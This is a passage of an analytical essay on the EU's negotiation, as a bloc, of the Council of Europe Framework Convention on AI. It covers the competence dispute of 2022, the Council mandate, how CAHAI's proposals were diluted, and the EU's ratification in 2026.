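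| International bodies | A committee of the treaty's parties and a European AI Board | Minor; more meetings |
| Rights of affected people | Little; mostly in CAHAI's text | An addition to EU law |
| Impact assessment | Both texts required checks on many of the same features | Real, with extra costs |
| Bans | CAHAI's text allowed bans on uses that the EU draft permitted | A possible conflict |

The worry about definitions was reasonable but premature. The Commission defined an AI system as software that uses listed techniques, such as machine learning or statistical methods, to produce outputs like predictions or decisions. CAHAI had agreed in 2020 only that a definition should be simple and technologically neutral. In the consultation, 48% of respondents preferred this kind of definition, and 16% wanted none. EU governments also disagreed among themselves. Finland's foreign ministry wanted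 no definition, and Malta's education ministry wanted one focused on automated decisions. France supported a neutral definition but objected that CAHAI's example described AI as reproducing human cognitive abilities, when AI often aims to surpass them.

CAHAI proposed defining "AI provider" and "AI user", terms the Commission also used. A treaty that gave them different meanings would have caused confusion over who owed which duty. CAHAI's term "AI subject" had no equivalent in the Commission's draft.

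CAHAI's text was somewhat stricter on supervision. CAHAI wanted states to consider rules ensuring that supervisory authorities were independent, whereas the Commission required the authorities to be organised to protect their objectivity and impartiality. A state could satisfy both by giving supervision to an independent authority.

The two assessments would have overlapped more. For a high-risk system, the maker's conformity assessment and a HUDERIA would both cover data quality, robustness and human oversight. A city using the system on personal data might also have to do a data protection impact assessment under the GDPR, making three assessments of one product. Much of the evidence would be the same, although only the HUDERIA would cover effects on democracy, and CAHAI wanted assessors to involve the people affected, more extensively if the harm could be severe. If states followed paragraph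 47, they could accept the maker's documents as part of the HUDERIA and require new work only on the local setting. Otherwise, the city would have to repeat some of the maker's work.

Bans were the most difficult case legally. CAHAI singled out some systems that infer emotions from biometric data as needing particular attention, whereas the Commission would have allowed emotion recognition if the people concerned were told about it. According to the first recital of the Commission's proposal, the regulation would prevent member states from restricting AI systems unless it explicitly authorised them to. If the treaty's parties had decided that emotion recognition in job interviews was unacceptable, Switzerland could have banned it, but Germany might have breached EU law by doing so.

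This conflict was still hypothetical in December 2021. Because CAHAI would have allowed bans only as a last resort, Germany could have argued that the AI Act's requirements for recruitment systems were enough. But if the other parties had disagreed, Germany could not have satisfied both sides with more paperwork.

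## How did the EU come to negotiate as a bloc in the successor committee?

The EU negotiated as a bloc because the planned treaty dealt with many of the same matters as the AI Act proposal. The Commission argued that this overlap gave the EU alone the power to conclude the treaty, although neither text was yet law. The Council of the EU accepted most of the argument in November 2022, after a dispute that delayed a round of negotiations by about seven weeks.

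### The CAI and the zero draft

The Committee of Ministers set up the CAI for 2022–2024 to negotiate the legal framework that CAHAI had only studied. The new committee first met in April 2022 and had until 15 November 2023 to draft a text. On 30 June 2022 the ministers told it to proceed "speedily" with a binding convention or framework convention, focused on general principles and open to states outside the Council of Europe. The committee was to take into account other legal frameworks, including those "under development", which plainly covered the AI Act proposal.

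The CAI's chair, Thomas Schneider of Switzerland, then circulated the zero draft. It kept much of CAHAI's scheme. It applied to public and private bodies, gave rights to "AI subjects" whatever the level of risk, and provided for additional measures where a system posed a "significant" or "unacceptable" risk. An annex on impact assessment was to follow. The draft also let the EU join the treaty and EU member states apply EU law among themselves.

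### The competence argument

The European Commission made its case on 18 August 2022 in its *Recommendation for a Council Decision authorising the opening of negotiations*, starting from Article 3(2) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU). Under that article, only the Union may conclude an international agreement in so far as doing so "may affect common rules or alter their scope". Where this exclusive external competence applies, member states cannot join the agreement themselves unless the Union empowers them to.

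The Commission next had to show that a treaty on AI could affect common rules. According to the EU Court of Justice, an agreement may do so if EU law already covers its area to a large extent. The Commission cited several rulings, including ones on broadcasters' rights and books for blind people. Because the test requires only overlap, a treaty that closely matched EU law would pass at least as easily as one that contradicted it. CAHAI's efforts to keep its definitions compatible with other instruments therefore did not preserve the member states' freedom to negotiate individually.

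The Commission listed many existing laws, including rules on machinery, toys, medical devices, consumer credit, data protection and discrimination. But few of these rules were specifically about AI. Most governed products and services that might use AI, or rights that AI might harm, so on their own they would probably have made a weak case for the EU to negotiate as a bloc.

The AI Act proposal filled the gap, because the Court had also held that the analysis must include future developments in EU law that are foreseeable at the time. The Commission had published its draft sixteen months earlier, and the European Parliament and the Council of the EU were negotiating it. They could still change the details, but a general EU law on AI was easy to foresee.

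The Commission then found a "very significant overlap" between the zero draft and its proposal in scope, nature and content. The claim about scope was the strongest, since both texts dealt with the design, development and use of AI by public and private bodies. The claim about nature was weaker, because the proposal was a directly applicable market regulation and the zero draft was a human rights treaty. The Commission was also concerned that the two texts might conflict over bans.

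Under Article 218 TFEU, the Commission recommends negotiations, and the Council of the EU authorises them, names the negotiator and may issue directives. The Commission proposed 24 directives, under which the treaty was to be fully compatible with the AI Act, "taking into account future developments in the legislative process", so the EU's negotiators would have to follow a text that was still changing. The negotiators were also to secure EU membership of the treaty and a disconnection clause, both of which the zero draft already offered.

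### The dispute of autumn 2022

The CAI met on 21–23 September 2022 to discuss the zero draft, before the Council of the EU had decided anything. Global Partners Digital, which followed the CAI as an observer, wrote in *Why the EU should reconsider its stance* (2022) that the Commission unexpectedly asked for more time to coordinate the treaty with the AI Act. It said this effectively barred EU member states from negotiating individually until the Commission had a mandate. The CAI moved its November meeting to January 2023.

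Eight organisations protested in a joint reply, AlgorithmWatch's *Civil society responds to the Council of Europe Treaty on AI*. They objected to the EU's suggestion that the committee start with less consequential parts of the treaty, such as the preamble, because EU states had already supported CAHAI's answers to many of the hard questions. They also opposed changes to how the CAI consulted observers. The organisations warned that if the Commission had to wait for the AI Act negotiations to end, states that would never be subject to the Act would have to wait too.

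They objected mainly to "aligning" the treaty with the AI Act, which they thought impossible without diminishing the Council of Europe, because the two texts had different purposes.

The EU had a reasonable legal case for a pause. If the Commission was right about competence, member states had no power to settle these matters individually, and the Commission could not yet settle them on their behalf. It also could not easily have asked much earlier, because the overlap it relied on was with a draft dated 30 June. Aligning the treaty with the AI Act was a more serious issue, as this could mean either avoiding contradictions or keeping the treaty from going further than the Act. The Commission's proposed directives suggested that the aim was to avoid contradictions, because they would have let parties give wider protection than the treaty required. However, a negotiator who must secure full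 compatibility with an unfinished law has a good reason to prefer vague wording.

The mandate came two months after the September meeting, well before the AI Act was finished, so the feared long delay did not happen. In January 2023 the EU's representatives still told the CAI several times that its timetable was ambitious and that the AI Act might come first, according to ICC's *Third Meeting of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a business observer's report that misdates the meeting by a year. The Committee of Ministers adopted the Framework Convention on 17 May 2024, four days before the Council of the EU approved the AI Act.

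### What the Council of the EU authorised

The Council of the European Union gave the Commission its negotiating mandate on 21 November 2022, in *Council Decision (EU) 2022/2349* (2022). It accepted that the treaty might affect existing and foreseeable EU rules, but authorised less than the Commission had asked for.

| Issue | Commission's recommendation | Council Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Matters to negotiate | The whole convention | Only matters of exclusive EU competence |
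| Legal basis | Article 218, on procedure | Also Article 114, on the internal market |
| Member states | No provision on their role | May take part in the talks and later sign, but should support the EU's negotiator |
| National security | Not mentioned | Each state's sole responsibility |
| Oversight | A committee, left unnamed | The telecommunications working party, with regular reports |

The governments had disagreed about national security. In October, the Czech presidency offered them two versions in the Council of the European Union's *Draft Council Decision authorising the opening of negotiations* (2022). The first stated that national security belonged to the member states and that the talks fell partly within their competence. The second omitted both statements and would have required the negotiators to keep national security out of the treaty because the AI Act did not cover it.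 The treaty's zero draft had included national security. The final decision contains both statements from the first version.

The Commission welcomed the mandate but called two parts of it "legally incorrect", in a statement issued with the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision authorising the opening of negotiations* (2022). It argued that nobody could fix the legal basis before knowing what the treaty would contain, and that its authority should extend to all the Union's competences, not only the exclusive ones. It reserved its rights but added that the entire convention appeared to fall within exclusive competence, in which case the limit would make little practical difference.

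### Speaking as a bloc

In CAHAI, EU states had spoken for themselves and sometimes disagreed openly. In the CAI, the Commission was to speak for all 27 on matters of exclusive competence, and the member states were to support it. The EU still had no vote of its own, so its influence came from the member states' votes.

The mandate probably also changed who shaped national positions. The civil society groups pointed out that justice and rights ministries handled the treaty, while ministries concerned with the market handled the AI Act. The Commission now had to consult the telecommunications working party, where governments had also discussed the mandate.

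Member states still spoke individually at the January 2023 meeting. Slovakia warned that requiring companies to use the HUDERIA could discourage the uptake of AI. The committee also discussed whether to draft the treaty in a closed group, which the United States had proposed in September with support from Canada and the United Kingdom. Slovenia and Austria were among the states that wanted to draw on the expertise of civil society and business. ICC reported that once the United Kingdom and the EU spoke for keeping the closed group, the other countries agreed unanimously. This is one observer's account of a procedural question, but it suggests that a common EU position could end a debate in which EU states had been taking the other side.

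Observers lost the most from that decision. They could comment in writing on finished sections and speak in the plenary, but they could not watch states bargain over the wording. The 19 Council of Europe members outside the EU kept their seats in the drafting group, but they now faced one negotiator who represented more than half of the committee's members and whose instructions were tied to a law the 19 had no part in making. A deal may have been easier to reach with one negotiator than with 27 delegations, but individual EU governments were presumably harder to win over.

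### What survived of CAHAI's proposals

The Framework Convention is much less specific than what CAHAI had proposed. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, compared the published drafts. The revised zero draft of February 2023 was still close to the original, and the large changes appeared in the draft of July 2023.

| Subject | Zero draft, 2022 | Framework Convention, 2024 |
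|---|---|---|
| Risk categories | "Significant" and "unacceptable" | None; measures depend on the severity and probability of harm |
| Bans | Additional measures for unacceptable risks | Each party assesses whether it needs bans or moratoria |
| Private companies | Covered in the same way as public bodies | Covered in the same way only when acting for public authorities |
| Affected people | Specific rights, such as access to records and human review | States must provide remedies, safeguards and notice |
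| Impact assessment | Method to follow in an annex | Required, but the HUDERIA is outside the treaty |
| National security | Included | Excluded |

A state must still "address" the risks from companies acting on their own behalf, but it can choose how. It may apply the treaty's principles to those companies or take "other appropriate measures", which can include voluntary ones, and it must declare its choice.

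The right to know that one is dealing with an AI system lasted longer than the other specific rights. The July 2023 draft still included it, along with the option, where appropriate, of dealing with a human instead. The final treaty provides for notice but drops both the word "right" and the option of a human. The rejected applicant for a housing allowance could have claimed a human review under CAHAI's scheme, but under the treaty she would depend on how her state turned the general safeguards into law.

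Stoyanova thinks the protection became less concrete, but that leaving out risk categories does not in itself weaken the obligations, because a treaty is more abstract than a regulation. This argument is persuasive for the categories but not very helpful for bans, since a government can make the required assessment and conclude that no ban is needed.

The softer wording on bans also removed the conflict that had threatened EU states in 2021. No other party can oblige the EU to ban a use of AI that EU market law permits. Under the disconnection clause in Article 27(2), EU member states that are parties apply EU rules among themselves, provided they respect the treaty's object and purpose and apply the treaty fully towards other parties.

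### How much was the EU's doing?

The record does not allow a firm answer, because the drafting group's meetings were confidential and the CAI's secretariat told Stoyanova in April 2025 that the preparatory works, including states' positions, were not public. The timing does not settle the question either, since the large changes came after both the EU's mandate and the creation of the closed group.

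The EU does not appear to have been behind the change on private companies. The Commission's proposed directives called for rules on "public and private entities across the AI value chain", and the October versions kept that wording. The EU later volunteered to apply the treaty's principles to private companies. Civil society groups blamed the United States, saying its participation had diluted the safeguards. This fits the outcome, because a state reluctant to regulate its companies would gain most from being able to choose its measures. But the accusation is unproven, and it came from groups that the American proposal had excluded from the drafting.

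The EU had more reason to welcome the loss of risk categories and binding bans, because a second set of either could have conflicted with the AI Act. But the United States and others that wanted flexibility could also have welcomed these changes. The exclusion of national security matches the AI Act and the presidency's second version of the mandate, but EU governments had disagreed about that version, and states outside the EU may have wanted the exclusion too. Even the disconnection clause, the provision most obviously made for the EU, was in the zero draft before the Commission had a mandate. The EU's clearest success was that it could join the treaty without changing the AI Act.

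### From signature to ratification

In June 2024, the Commission proposed that the EU sign the treaty. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) argued that the treaty's scope coincided with that of the AI Act, so only the EU, rather than its member states, should become a party. This reasoning was somewhat circular, because the EU had used the expected overlap to obtain a mandate, negotiated for compatibility with the AI Act, and then relied on that overlap to claim the sole right to join. By then, however, the AI Act was no longer just a proposal.

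The EU signed the treaty in Vilnius on 5 September 2024, the day it opened for signature. Ten states signed with it, including the United Kingdom, the United States, Norway and Israel. On 3 June 2025 the European Commission proposed that the EU conclude the treaty, which means consenting to be bound by it (*Proposal for a Council Decision*, 2025). Parliament gave its consent on 11 March 2026 by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Parliament, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). The Council of the EU approved the treaty on 21 April, and the EU ratified it in Chișinău on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026).

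Ratification did not by itself bring the treaty into force, because that requires five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe member states. The EU counts towards the five but not the three, because it is not a member state, and its own members are not ratifying separately.

Under the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026), the EU implements the treaty "exclusively" through the AI Act and other relevant EU law, with the AI Act covering almost all of it. An attached declaration commits the EU to applying the treaty's principles and obligations to private companies through the same laws. The Commission considers the treaty and the AI Act fully consistent, noting that both provide for risk management, record-keeping, notice to people interacting with AI, and complaints to an authority.

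This is convincing for high-risk systems, which the AI Act covers in detail. It is less convincing for a system that is not on the high-risk list but still harms someone's rights, since the treaty covers any AI system that could do so. For such a system, the EU would have to rely on its other laws, such as those on data protection, discrimination and online platforms.

The 2026 decision settled the November 2022 dispute largely in the Commission's favour. The ministers accepted that the Union had exclusive competence over the treaty and that only the Union should join. In return, each member state may send a representative with the EU's delegation to the Conference of the Parties, the body that will oversee the treaty. The ministers also stated that the division of powers must be assessed again for any future agreement.

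The main unsettled point is how many votes the EU will have in that body. The EU wants 27, one for each member state. If it cannot get them, the Commission is to propose that the member states join alongside the Union. The disconnection clause, which governs relations between EU states that are parties to the treaty, would then have a practical effect. Under the present arrangement, no EU state is a party.
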